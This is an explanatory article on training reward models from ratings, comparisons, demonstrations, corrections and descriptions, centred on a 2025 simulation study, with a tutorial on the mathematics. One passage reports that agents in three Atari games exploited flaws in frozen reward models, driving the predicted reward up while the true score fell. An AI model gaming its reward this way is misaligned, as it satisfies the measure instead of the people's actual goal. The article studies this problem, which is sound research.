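# Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types: Training Reward Models on Ratings, Comparisons, Demonstrations, Corrections and Descriptions

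## What is reward learning from feedback, and why use more than one type?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use a person's feedback to infer what they want, then train an agent to do it. An agent is any program that chooses actions, such as a robot controller, a game player or a chatbot. People can score what the agent did, pick the better of two attempts, show it how to do the task, or fix one of its mistakes. The field has largely settled on having people choose between two attempts. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in simulated control tasks, then tried using all six together.

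### From rewards to reward models

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At every time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour. Researchers often discount later rewards so that they count for a little less. Before training can begin, someone has to write the function that computes the reward.

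In Walker2d, a standard test task, the agent controls a simulated two-legged robot that should walk forward. The reward increases with forward speed and includes a small penalty for using the motors. In the software library Gymnasium, the default weights are 1 for speed and 0.001 for the penalty. The documentation of an older library, Gym, also lists one point for every time step that the robot stays up. The formula has no term for a natural gait, so a robot that lurches along on one leg gets the same reward as one that strides, if both move at the same speed with the same effort.

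Reward functions for household tasks are even harder to write. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to compute a suitable reward from the robot's sensor readings. If the reward only roughly approximates what the person wants, the agent often maximises it without satisfying them.

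Their solution was to learn the reward from people, an approach now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts, and its policy is trained to increase the predicted reward. Software picks pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person says which is better. A neural network, the reward model, is trained to fit all the judgements collected so far. Because the reward model supplies the rewards, people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula. Developers have since used RLHF widely to fine-tune language models, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it an important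 tool for deploying the latest machine-learning systems.

### Turning choices into numbers

A comparison contains no score, so the reward model needs some link between the returns it predicts and the choices people make. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two clips A and B with predicted returns R(A) and R(B), it gives

P(person prefers A) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

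where β is the rationality coefficient, a number for how reliably the person picks the better clip. Suppose that the predicted returns are 2 and 1, and β is 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, and the probability that the person prefers A is 7.39/10.11, or 0.73. With β at 0 the choice would be a coin flip. With β at 5 the same gap of one point would give 0.993, and as β grows without limit the person never errs.

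Training compares these probabilities with what people chose. The penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person picked A, and 1.31 if they picked B. Training changes the network's predicted rewards more when the penalty is larger. Christiano and colleagues compared the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the chance that one beats the other. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This caps the probability of any choice at 0.95.

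The formula depends only on the difference between the two returns. Adding 50 points to both leaves the probability at 0.73. So if the robot stays up throughout two clips of equal length, the bonus for staying up cancels, and comparing the clips gives no information about it.

Fitting a single score to people's preferences may not be justified. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern justifies it if preferences obey certain axioms, but Lambert's course notes, the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, argue that essentially none of them hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular, and have several dimensions that the reward model flattens into one. Other types of feedback would not obviously fix this, since they are also reduced to one score. The narrower argument for using them is that a comparison conveys very little information. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018),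 in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, estimated that comparisons yielded a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and also argued for a broader range of feedback than pairwise choice.

### Six types in three pairs

The six feedback types in the 2025 paper form three pairs, each with an absolute type, which stands on its own, and a relative type, which compares one thing with another.

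Ratings and comparisons evaluate behaviour that the agent has already produced. A rating is a score from 1 to 10 for one segment of at most 50 time steps. If a person gives the walker a 7, the score doesn't show which steps earned it or whether the problem was speed or balance, and another person may mean something different by a 7. A comparison states which of two segments is better, or that they are equal. People don't need to keep a consistent scale to compare segments, and Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people in some domains. But a comparison doesn't record how much better one segment is, so a stumble and a steady stride can each be marked as better than a fall, with nothing to show that the stride was better by more.

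Demonstrations and corrections supply better behaviour. A demonstration is an example of good walking, given without reference to anything the agent did. It doesn't show why the walking is good (a brisk upright gait fits a reward for speed and also a reward for posture) or how bad the alternatives are, including the half-fallen positions that a good walker never gets into. Someone must also be able to produce the demonstration, which is hard for a machine with many joints and an inhuman shape. A correction improves a particular segment of the agent's behaviour, for instance by moving a foot forward in time to stop a stumble. The corrected segment only has to be better than the original, so it may still be mediocre, and the correction carries no direct information about anything that both versions share.

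Descriptions and descriptive preferences apply to kinds of state and action rather than to a particular segment. A description assigns a value to one kind, for example "leaning far back while pushing off hard is worth −2". It can cover many moments at once, but it does not show the agent how to get out of such a state, and the person has to put a number on something abstract. In a descriptive preference, the person says only which of two kinds of state and action is better.

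### Feedback as a choice

Six types of feedback would seem to need six theories of what people mean by them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice that the person makes, more or less rationally, in light of the reward they have in mind. To use the idea one has to specify a set of options C from which the person chose, a mapping ψ from each option to robot behaviour (they call it the grounding function), and the rationality coefficient β. The probability of choosing option c is then

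P(c) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

where r gives the return of a stretch of behaviour and the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

For a comparison, the options are the two segments on the screen. Each option is already a piece of behaviour, so the mapping leaves it unchanged, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

A correction takes more thought. When a person pushes a robot arm, the options are all the pushes they could have made, and the mapping turns a push into a full movement by bending the rest of the planned path smoothly around it. On this reading the person has turned down every other push as well. If the chosen one leads to a predicted return of 2 and the only alternatives lead to 1 and 0, its probability at β = 1 is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. A more modest reading has just two options, the original movement and the improved one, and the formula is Bradley-Terry again.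 Metz and colleagues list the wide set of options in their 2025 paper, but the condition that they draw from a correction is the modest one, as their constraints for a person who never errs show:

| Feedback type | What it implies about the reward |
|---|---|
| Rating | The segment's return equals the score |
| Comparison | The chosen segment's return is at least the other's |
| Demonstration | The demonstration's return is at least that of every possible segment |
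| Correction | The corrected segment's return is at least the original's |
| Description | The reward for that kind of state and action equals the stated value |
| Descriptive preference | The reward for the chosen kind is at least the other's |

Ratings and descriptions fit the scheme badly. In the 2025 paper, a rating maps to the segment itself whatever the score, so the choice formula makes a 2 as likely as a 9 and the score gives no information about the reward. The paper therefore uses the choice formula for relative feedback and treats scores as numbers for the reward model to predict. Jeon and colleagues had handled the simpler case of praise and punishment by mapping praise to what the robot did and punishment to what the person had expected it to do.

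On paper, the scheme makes it simple to combine types of feedback. If the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is fixed, their probabilities multiply, each with its own β. A robot can also work out which type of feedback would be most informative. In simulations that Jeon and colleagues ran, demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. But the robot can't observe the set of options a person is choosing from, and if it assumes the wrong set, it can infer a worse reward. According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), reviewers at first wondered whether the framework was more than a literature review with a unifying theory, but concluded that it helped in comparing existing methods.

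### Earlier combinations

Researchers had been combining two or three types of feedback for some years before 2025. Ibarz and colleagues first trained agents to imitate an expert's play in nine Atari games, then trained a reward model on comparisons while the agents went on learning. With about 1,000 comparisons, the agents beat pure imitation in seven of the games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where an agent must explore for a long time before it scores, comparisons alone led to no progress. In *Enduro*, the expert played rather poorly and the demonstrations made the agent perform worse.

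Most of the comparisons in that study came from a program that read the game's true score. When people made the comparisons instead, agents performed similarly in most games, better in one and clearly worse in three. The team also froze trained reward models and used them to train new agents. In three games, these agents exploited flaws in the reward model, and the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score fell sharply. When feedback continued during training, annotators could penalize this behavior as it appeared.

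Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trained a single reward model for a robot arm on comparisons drawn from all three types of feedback. Software makes slightly distorted copies of a demonstrated path, and the model learns to score the original above the copies. It also learns to score a corrected stretch above both its own distorted copies and the robot's first attempt, while rankings provide comparisons directly. With six inputs from a simulated person, the model trained on two of each type did better than every version trained on one or two types. However, the types were not tested in quite the same way. The robot received all its demonstrations at once but relearned after each correction, which Mehta and Losey say accounts for part of the corrections' strength.

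Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm three tasks, with five people on each task. The combined method beat two other algorithms on all three tasks and a third algorithm on one. These algorithms differed from the combined method in more than the feedback they used, so the results support the method as a whole more than they support mixing feedback types.

### Collecting several types from people

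Researchers lacked a common tool for collecting many types of feedback from the same people. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) built one, described in *RLHF-Blender*. The team included three of the later paper's four authors. Users can rate episodes with a slider, rank them by dragging, enter a better action at a chosen moment, record demonstrations, or brush over the important parts of an image.

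Software translates each input into a standard encoding with four fields: the target, whether the feedback concerns a particular instance or a general feature, the information itself, and metadata such as the time and the user. A rating of 7 for the walker would be stored as a segment, the label "instance", the score 7 and a timestamp. A correction would have an action in place of the score, and a description would have the label "feature".

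The system was meant to measure the quality of human feedback, whereas most earlier work had assumed a value for β. Metz and colleagues wrote that experiments can separate the influences of feedback type, task and training progress. They argued that personality, knowledge and mental effort also matter but are harder to disentangle. They suggested estimating β as a weighted sum of such influences. In 2023 the system was still under development and had not been tested in a large user study.

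The 2025 paper studies the same types plus descriptive preferences, and uses simulated rather than human feedback. Metz and colleagues ask how to define, model and simulate different explicit types of feedback consistently, what characterizes the reward functions learned from each type, and whether reward models trained on different types can be combined for robust learning.

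## How does the study simulate six kinds of feedback and learn from them?

Metz and colleagues simulated human feedback with a program that had access to the ground-truth reward, the reward function built into the test environment. The program produced all six types of feedback from one pool of recorded behaviour. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each type, then trained new agents that received only the reward models' predictions as reward.

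### Recording behaviour to judge

In six of the ten environments, a simulated robot (such as the walker) must move forward. In another, a robot arm must sweep an object into a hole, and the remaining three are driving tasks. For each environment, the team trained five agents on the ground-truth reward from different random starts and kept the best four as expert policies. The experts varied in quality, and in Walker2d their scores ranged from 3,717 to 5,860.

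The team recorded 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the experts saved at different stages of training, because finished experts alone would show little bad behaviour to criticise. Software cut the recordings into segments of at most 50 steps with random starting points, and stored the simulator's state so that another agent could later start from the same position. Each environment has five datasets of 10,000 segments, so that the results don't depend on a single sample.

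### From recordings to feedback

For ratings, the program calculates each segment's return by adding up its true rewards, with later rewards discounted. It divides the range of returns into ten bins of equal width and rates each segment by its bin number, from 1 to 10. If returns run from 0 to 100, Segment A, with a return of 87, gets a 9, and Segment B, with 42, gets a 5.

In the driving tasks the discount factor is 0.8 per step, so the first ten steps account for about 89% of the total weight in a 50-step segment. A car that drives well for ten steps and then badly for forty could still get a high rating. But for the walker the factor is 0.99, so the fiftieth step counts 61% as much as the first.

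Comparisons use the same returns, so A beats B. The program leaves out any pair whose returns differ by less than 10% of the standard deviation of returns. If that standard deviation is 20, it drops pairs less than 2 points apart.

To correct segment B, the program restores B's starting state and lets each of the four experts act from there. The best attempt scores 70, which beats B's 42, so it becomes a correction. It may fall short of A's 87 because the robot was already toppling when B began, which would limit the score an expert could reach. If the experts restarted from A's first state and scored at most 85, the program would discard the attempt because it didn't beat A's 87.

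The study uses the same expert segments, without the originals, as demonstrations. The segment that scored 70 is therefore also a demonstration, although A was better. It doesn't meet the formal definition, which requires a demonstration to be at least as good as every possible segment.

To simulate descriptions, the program groups similar moments. It represents each moment as a list of numbers for the state and the action, then applies k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters around their averages. With 10,000 clusters and segments of full length, a cluster holds about 50 moments on average. The program then averages the states, actions and true rewards in each cluster. If one cluster contains upright mid-stride moments with an average reward of 1.8 and another contains half-fallen moments with an average of 0.4, a descriptive preference records only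 that the first is better.

| Feedback type | What the reward model receives in the example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A with the score 9, B with the score 5 | Squared error |
| Comparison | A is better than B | Cross-entropy |
| Correction | The expert's segment is better than B | Cross-entropy |
| Demonstration | The expert's segment is better than random behaviour | Cross-entropy |
| Description | The average upright moment, with the value 1.8 | Squared error |
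| Descriptive preference | The upright moment is better than the half-fallen one | Cross-entropy |

### Training the reward models

For a rating, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is the squared difference between the score and the sum of the predicted rewards:

loss = (score − Σ r̂)²

where r̂ is the predicted reward for one step. If the predictions for segment A add up to 7, the loss is (9 − 7)², or 4. For a description there is only one prediction to check, and a prediction of 1.5 against a value of 1.8 costs 0.09. The two models end up on different scales. A score of 9 spread over 50 steps is 0.18 per step, while the description model predicts about 1.8 for a similar moment.

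The other four types use cross-entropy, which is the Bradley-Terry penalty described earlier. For the correction, the penalty depends only on the predicted returns of the two segments, not on their true returns of 70 and 42. Labels in the main experiments contain no errors, which the paper expresses as an infinite rationality coefficient. Training needs a finite coefficient, because an infinite one would make every penalty either zero or infinite. In the losses as the paper writes them, the labels come from discounted returns, but the predicted rewards are summed without a discount. In the driving tasks, the model therefore weights all fifty steps equally when fitting a choice that depended mostly on the first ten.

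A demonstration comes with no rejected alternative, so the team paired each one with a segment of random behaviour, which they found worked better than using other suboptimal behaviour. But random behaviour is easy to tell from an expert's, so a model could keep its loss low without learning to distinguish a good walk from a mediocre one.

Each reward model for the simulated robots is a neural network with six layers of 256 units that predicts a reward from a state and an action. A technique called Masksembles, applied after each fully connected layer, uses four fixed masks to switch off different sets of units, so one network contains four smaller, partly overlapping ones. The model averages their predictions, and the amount they disagree gives a rough measure of uncertainty. This takes less computation and memory than training four separate networks.

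The main study uses an internal ensemble for all six feedback types, though it may not suit them all equally. In a preliminary experiment with a simpler setup on the half-cheetah, ensembles brought agents trained on comparisons or descriptions up to the level of agents trained on the true reward, but made agents trained on ratings, demonstrations or corrections perform worse. That experiment covered only one environment and four runs.

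The reward model trains for at most 100 passes over the data, stopping early if it no longer improves on held-out examples. It then stays fixed while an agent trains on it, whereas the method of Christiano and colleagues keeps updating the reward model during agent training. Metz and colleagues warn that their reward models are well defined only for behaviour like that in the datasets, so they did not expect agents to surpass the experts easily.

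### Adding mistakes

People make errors, so the team also trained reward models on corrupted feedback. A single noise level, which ranged from 0.1 to 3.0 in the tests, controls the amount of corruption for all six feedback types.

To add noise to a rating, the program draws a new score from a bell curve centred on the original and cut off at 1 and 10. The curve's standard deviation is ten points times the noise level. The appendix describes this method, but the formula in the main text, read literally, would add at least one point to every rating.

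Because the noise curve is cut off at the ends of the scale, a rating of 9 has more room to fall than to rise. At a noise level of 0.5, ratings that began as 9 average about 6.3, and those that began as 2 average about 4.7. The noise pulls the averages closer together but keeps their order. At a level of 3.0, both averages are close to 5.5 and the ratings are nearly useless. Noise is added to descriptions in the same way, scaled to the range of cluster rewards and cut off at the ends of that range.

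For comparisons, corrections and descriptive preferences, the program adds noise to the underlying returns or rewards and then recomputes the label. Near-ties flip most often, because a label changes only when the noise outweighs the gap. With returns from 0 to 100 and a noise level of 0.1, the noise on each return has a standard deviation of about 10 points. A choice between 87 and 42 then flips less than 0.1% of the time, while a choice between 47 and 42 flips about 36% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model has the same general pattern. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme may understate human error, since people also misclick or misunderstand the task, which can flip even an obvious choice.

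For demonstrations, the program simulates mistakes by adding noise to the recorded states and actions, in proportion to how much each one normally varies. Flipping the label would mean that the person preferred random behavior to an expert's, which is not how demonstrators go wrong. The authors chose to add noise for simplicity, because it works on data they had already collected. But when a person makes the walker lean too far, it stumbles on the next step and the person must then recover. The program adds noise to each moment separately, so the next state no longer follows from the last action, and some of the poses may be physically impossible.

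*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares three of the original study's four authors, simulated demonstrators who were more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chose worse ones. It ran their choices in the environment, so a mistake led to the states it would really cause. It also sampled comparisons directly from the Bradley-Terry model.

### Equal numbers of labels, unequal information

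The study matches the number of segments and clusters, but the labels don't carry equal amounts of information. Metz and colleagues did not measure this, so the following is inferred from how they built the data. A comparison picks one of two segments of up to 50 steps each, so its label carries at most one bit. A rating has ten possible values and carries at most 3.3 bits. A description gives the average true reward for a single kind of step, to many decimal places, so the reward model doesn't have to work out which of 50 steps produced the reward. Since every recorded moment belongs to some cluster, 10,000 descriptions come close to a lookup table of the true reward.

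Descriptive preferences are fairer to measure against comparisons, because both types of feedback carry at most one bit per label. Descriptive preferences still have the advantage of applying to single steps.

When the team trained on fewer labels in one experiment, performance held up relatively well with comparisons but got noticeably worse with ratings and descriptions. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that descriptions are richer, because the team sampled randomly from the 10,000 small clusters instead of regrouping the behaviour into fewer, larger ones. A sample of a tenth of the clusters therefore left most kinds of moment without any description. The team also cautions against reading too much into the result for ratings and descriptions.

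Some types of feedback would also take a person more work than others. At the three to five seconds per pair that Christiano and colleagues reported, 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours. Giving 10,000 expert demonstrations would take far more work, and a description in this form would require someone to put an exact value on a list of averaged joint angles, speeds and motor commands. Baur and colleagues used far fewer demonstrations than comparisons, with 4 demonstrations and 256 comparisons in two of their control tasks.

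### How well does the simulation match people?

Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types describes the experts as the study's biggest limitation. Ratings and descriptions come directly from the true reward, while demonstrations and corrections come from policies that may be far from optimal. If corrections perform badly, weak experts could be the cause. Choosing the best of four attempts helps, but the choice is based only on the segment's return, so an expert that lunges forward could be chosen for its return over 50 steps even if it would fall on the next one.

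People may also judge behaviour against what they expected. Someone who sees the walker start off half-fallen might give segment B more than a 5, because even an expert could reach only 70 from there. Metz and colleagues explored basing ratings on how far a segment falls short of an expert's estimate of future reward. In the robot tasks, the results were nearly the same as with ordinary returns, and they kept ordinary returns for the main study. They thought the alternative would be more useful where rewards are rare, as in many Atari games.

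The simulated ratings use equal-width bins, so the step from 4 to 5 equals the step from 9 to 10, as squared error assumes. A person might give 5s freely but almost never a 10, so the steps in human ratings may be unequal. Baur and colleagues therefore treat ratings as ordered categories, and their model can learn unevenly spaced boundaries.

Most large-scale evidence from real people covers comparisons. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, hired about 100 crowd workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. On a left-turn driving task, the workers' labels agreed with the researchers' own 98% of the time after the team added five worked examples and filtered out inaccurate labels. Careful collection can evidently remove most careless errors, at least on that task.

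Yuan and colleagues then trained some agents on the crowd's comparisons and others on comparisons computed from the true reward. The crowd's labels gave higher average scores in all five Atari games tested, but the difference was large in *Breakout* (33.5 against 3.0) and negligible in *Pong*. On nine sets of robot recordings, the results depended on the training algorithm. With one algorithm and a simple reward model, the average scores were 73.3 for the crowd's labels and 73.7 for the computed labels, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. With another algorithm, they were 51.9 and 74.8. These averages cover only three runs per task, and some varied widely.

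Adding noise to perfect labels would not easily explain the Atari results. Yuan and colleagues suggest that labels computed from rewards reflect only the short term, while people consider the wider situation. In the walker task, the instructions told people to prefer a robot that walks normally over one that goes further on one leg, though the standard reward ignores gait. A simulation that measures error against that reward would count this preference as a mistake.

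Using one noise level for all six types shows how a similar amount of corruption affects each type, but people may be much more reliable at giving some types of feedback than others. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied this in a small grid world with coloured tiles in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*. They estimated the rationality coefficient for each type from feedback on known rewards, then used it to infer unknown rewards.

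In the study's simulations, assuming that people were more rational than they were did much more harm than assuming they were less rational. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person with a rationality coefficient of 1 picks an option that is worse by one point with probability 0.27. A learner that assumes a coefficient of 5 puts that probability at only 0.007, so it takes the mistake as strong evidence against the true reward.

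Ghosal and colleagues also found that demonstrations conveyed more than comparisons when people were highly rational but less when they were erratic, even when both types had the same rationality coefficient. An erratic demonstrator can choose from a huge range of behaviour, much of it uninformative, whereas software can choose two informative options for a person to compare. The ranking of feedback types could therefore change with the level of noise, even if all types were equally noisy.

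The test with people had only seven participants, who gave comparisons and demonstrations. The researchers deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Participants answered the comparisons almost perfectly, and estimating the coefficient helped with the demonstrations. Because the slippery controls made demonstrations harder, the test shows that reliability can differ by feedback type, but not how much it differs with ordinary controls.

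Some biases also affect one type of feedback but not another. A person who is too optimistic about an action's results may plan a bad demonstration but still judge two finished segments correctly. In the simulations, adjusting the rationality coefficient did not fix this optimism. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that additive Gaussian noise is a simple assumption and call for studies with people to find suitable values for each type.

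## Which feedback types train good agents, and how much does noise hurt?

In simulations by Metz and colleagues, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally trained the best agents, and noise often did little harm. A close match to the true reward did not guarantee a strong agent, and some reward models that matched it poorly still trained strong ones.

### Agents trained on one type of feedback

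The six tasks with moving robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper, Ant, Humanoid and Swimmer, run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The sweeping task comes from MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks, and the driving tasks are set on a motorway, at a merge and at a roundabout. The new agents trained with the same settings as the experts. The team did five runs for each feedback type, one per dataset, and scored the agents on the true reward.

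One baseline was an agent trained on the ground-truth reward. The other was trained by behavioural cloning, in which a small network learns to copy the expert's action in each state. It used about 500,000 examples and no reward model.

In three environments, some types of feedback produced agents that matched the experts. In Swimmer and Ant, agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences did best overall, though demonstrations beat every other type in Swimmer. With only five runs per type, small differences are weak evidence that one type is better than another.

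Descriptions unsurprisingly worked well, since the simulated ones came close to a lookup table of the true reward. Descriptive preferences also worked well, which is more informative because each label carries at most one bit, the same as a comparison. This suggests that much of the advantage comes from judging single moments rather than from exact scores.

The scale of the predicted rewards may also have affected the ranking. The Hopper and Humanoid agents trained with SAC, an algorithm that adds a bonus for varied actions to the reward, and the team did not rescale the predicted rewards for it. Rating models predict much smaller rewards per step than description models, so the bonus could have interfered more with learning from ratings. SAC adjusts the size of the bonus as it learns, which may have offset some of this effect.

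Baur and colleagues found no overall winner when they trained agents on one type at a time with a different learning method. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores about 100:

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 |
| Grid world with rare rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 |
| Grid world with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 |
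| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 |

Demonstrations trained the best agents in four of the six tasks, even though agents in the grid worlds learned from either one demonstration, 64 comparisons or 64 ratings. Comparisons trained the best agent only in the grid world with a trap. The experiments did not include corrections or descriptions.

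### Noise and fewer labels

In the 2025 study, agents often performed well even when noise had made their reward models much less accurate. Noise affected agents less in Hopper and HalfCheetah than in Swimmer. Descriptions were the most robust to noise of the six feedback types. Noise had a large effect on them only in Swimmer, where agents trained on noisy descriptions did better than agents trained on perfect ones. The team used three runs at each noise level, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

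Noise also reduced the correlation between the reward models' predictions and the true reward. In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the drop was larger for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. Ratings and descriptions receive the same kind of noise, but a rating model divides each noisy score among 50 steps, which probably makes the errors harder to average out. The correlation for demonstrations was already lower and changed less. That may only be because their models were trained to distinguish expert behaviour from random behaviour, which is still easy when the expert behaviour is slightly distorted.

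Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise acts like label smoothing, which replaces a label of 100% with something like 90% to keep a network from becoming overconfident. The noise they add mostly flips preferences between nearly tied pairs, so they think it makes the model learn more from pairs that clearly differ.

The earlier example with a noise level of 0.1 shows how this could work. A pair with returns of 47 and 42 flips about 36% of the time. Over many such pairs, the reward model fits best if it gives the better segment a 0.64 probability of being preferred, which means a predicted gap of about 0.6 under Bradley-Terry with β = 1. A pair with returns of 87 and 42 almost never flips, so its best predicted gap is about 7. Without noise, the labels for both pairs push the predicted gap up without limit. The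 model can therefore learn how much better one segment is from noisy choices, but not from perfect ones.

The team did not test this explanation, which they could have done by smoothing the labels directly. It also can't account for the result with descriptions in Swimmer, because descriptions don't involve pairs. For that result, they suggest that noise acted as regularisation, keeping the network from fitting its data too closely.

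Noise did far more damage when Baur and colleagues had their learning method overestimate people's reliability. In the grid world with a cliff, the average score fell from 80.4 to 15.0 with demonstrations, from 59.2 to 46.9 with comparisons and from 41.1 to 29.6 with ratings. These results show that demonstrations can be very sensitive to errors when the errors have realistic consequences and the learner treats every action as reliable. They don't show which feedback type is inherently most fragile, because the researchers did not match the amount of noise across types.

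In the 2025 study, all six feedback types trained worse agents with fewer labels, though performance dropped relatively little with comparisons. The team sampled the labels at random, which puts descriptions at a disadvantage, so the test measures the effect of missing labels rather than how many labels each type needs.

### Why didn't a close match to the true reward mean a good agent?

Metz and colleagues compared each reward model's predictions with the true reward on recordings kept out of training. In the MuJoCo tasks, most feedback types gave a high correlation. Corrections and demonstrations gave lower correlations, which Metz and colleagues attribute to their dependence on the expert policies. But correlation did not predict how well the agents performed. In Humanoid, correlations were lower than in the other MuJoCo tasks, yet agents came close to the experts, particularly with demonstrations.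 In Ant, agents performed poorly despite high correlations. On their project page, Metz and colleagues call it surprising that rewards with a low correlation could train strong agents.

One reason this can happen is reward shaping, which changes the reward for each step without changing the best policy. It assigns a number called a potential, Φ, to every state, then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor.

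Suppose that a robot starts three squares from a goal. It gets 10 points for stepping onto the goal and loses 1 point for any other step. The four squares, from start to goal, have potentials of 0, 6, 12 and 0, and there is no discounting:

| Move | True reward | Shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to second square | −1 | 6 − 0 = 6 | 5 |
| Second to third square | −1 | 12 − 6 = 6 | 5 |
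| Third square to goal | 10 | 0 − 12 = −12 | −2 |
| Total | 8 | 0 | 8 |

A robot that returns to the start once on its way to the goal gets a total of 6 under either reward. The potentials cancel along any route from the start to the goal, so the direct route scores higher by the same margin under both rewards. Yet the correlation between the two rewards along the direct route is −1, the worst possible.

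Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a measure that allows for shaping, called EPIC distance. It first converts each reward function R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Raising the potential of a state lowers the reward for leaving it, but it lowers the average reward for leaving it by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms. It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. In the example above, it is 0.

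In a maze task, EPIC distance predicted performance well. Reward models trained on numerical rewards or comparisons had distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, and their agents scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. Two models trained on demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents scored −27 and −31.

Metz and colleagues did not measure EPIC distance or test whether shaping explains their results. The Humanoid results may have a simpler explanation. By default, a Humanoid agent in Gymnasium gets 5 points for every step it stays up, or 5,000 over a full episode, and the study's experts scored between 5,683 and 6,255. A reward model that gave high scores to upright postures but did not account for speed might correlate poorly with the true reward among walking robots, and still train an agent to get most of the experts' score.

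Shaping also wouldn't explain Ant, where the match was good but the agents were weak. Those agents may have reached states that the recordings didn't cover. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a reward that was identical to the true reward in their maze except near one spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Random behaviour rarely reached the spot, so the EPIC distance on data from random behaviour was only 0.02, but agents trained on the reward scored −30. On a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which reached more of the maze, the distance rose to 0.40.

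Correlation also ignores constant errors, even when they change which behavior is best. If a walking robot gets 2 points per step and a reward model predicts 3 points too few every time, the correlation is still perfect. But the predicted reward is -1 per step, so if a fall ends the episode, the robot's best plan is to fall immediately. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't correct this error, because the constant cancels. EPIC ignores constants too, since its theory assumes that episodes go on forever.

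*STARC* (2023), by Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, including Gleave, made a broader criticism of EPIC. Gleave and his earlier colleagues had proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent can lose, but only for optimal policies, which agents rarely find. *STARC* showed that EPIC gives no such guarantee for the paper's own measure of worst-case loss, which covers all policies. The paper's alternatives to EPIC do give this guarantee, but they require knowing how the environment responds to actions.

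Baur and colleagues' results suggest that shaping only partly explains why a reward with a poor EPIC distance can train a good agent. In the grid world with a cliff, demonstrations had the largest distance of the three types, 0.65, but trained the best agents, while ratings had the smallest, 0.59, and trained the worst. A distance of 0.65 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.15 with the true reward, even after removing the effect of shaping. A reward can be wrong about most of the grid and still guide the agent along a good path.

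A similar gap appears in language models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a perfectly accurate reward model trained a language model more slowly than less accurate ones did, because it gave the model's answers very similar rewards. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models' accuracy on the RewardBench2 benchmark correlated negatively with how much they improved language models.

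### Are comparisons overrated?

Metz and colleagues write that their results challenge the "presumed superiority" of comparisons, and other feedback types can indeed match or beat comparisons when labels are perfect and plentiful. But developers use comparisons largely because people find them quick and easy, and the study didn't measure human effort. Comparisons also did relatively well when labels were scarce. The case for replacing comparisons with descriptions is weak until someone shows that people can give descriptions as precise as the simulated ones.

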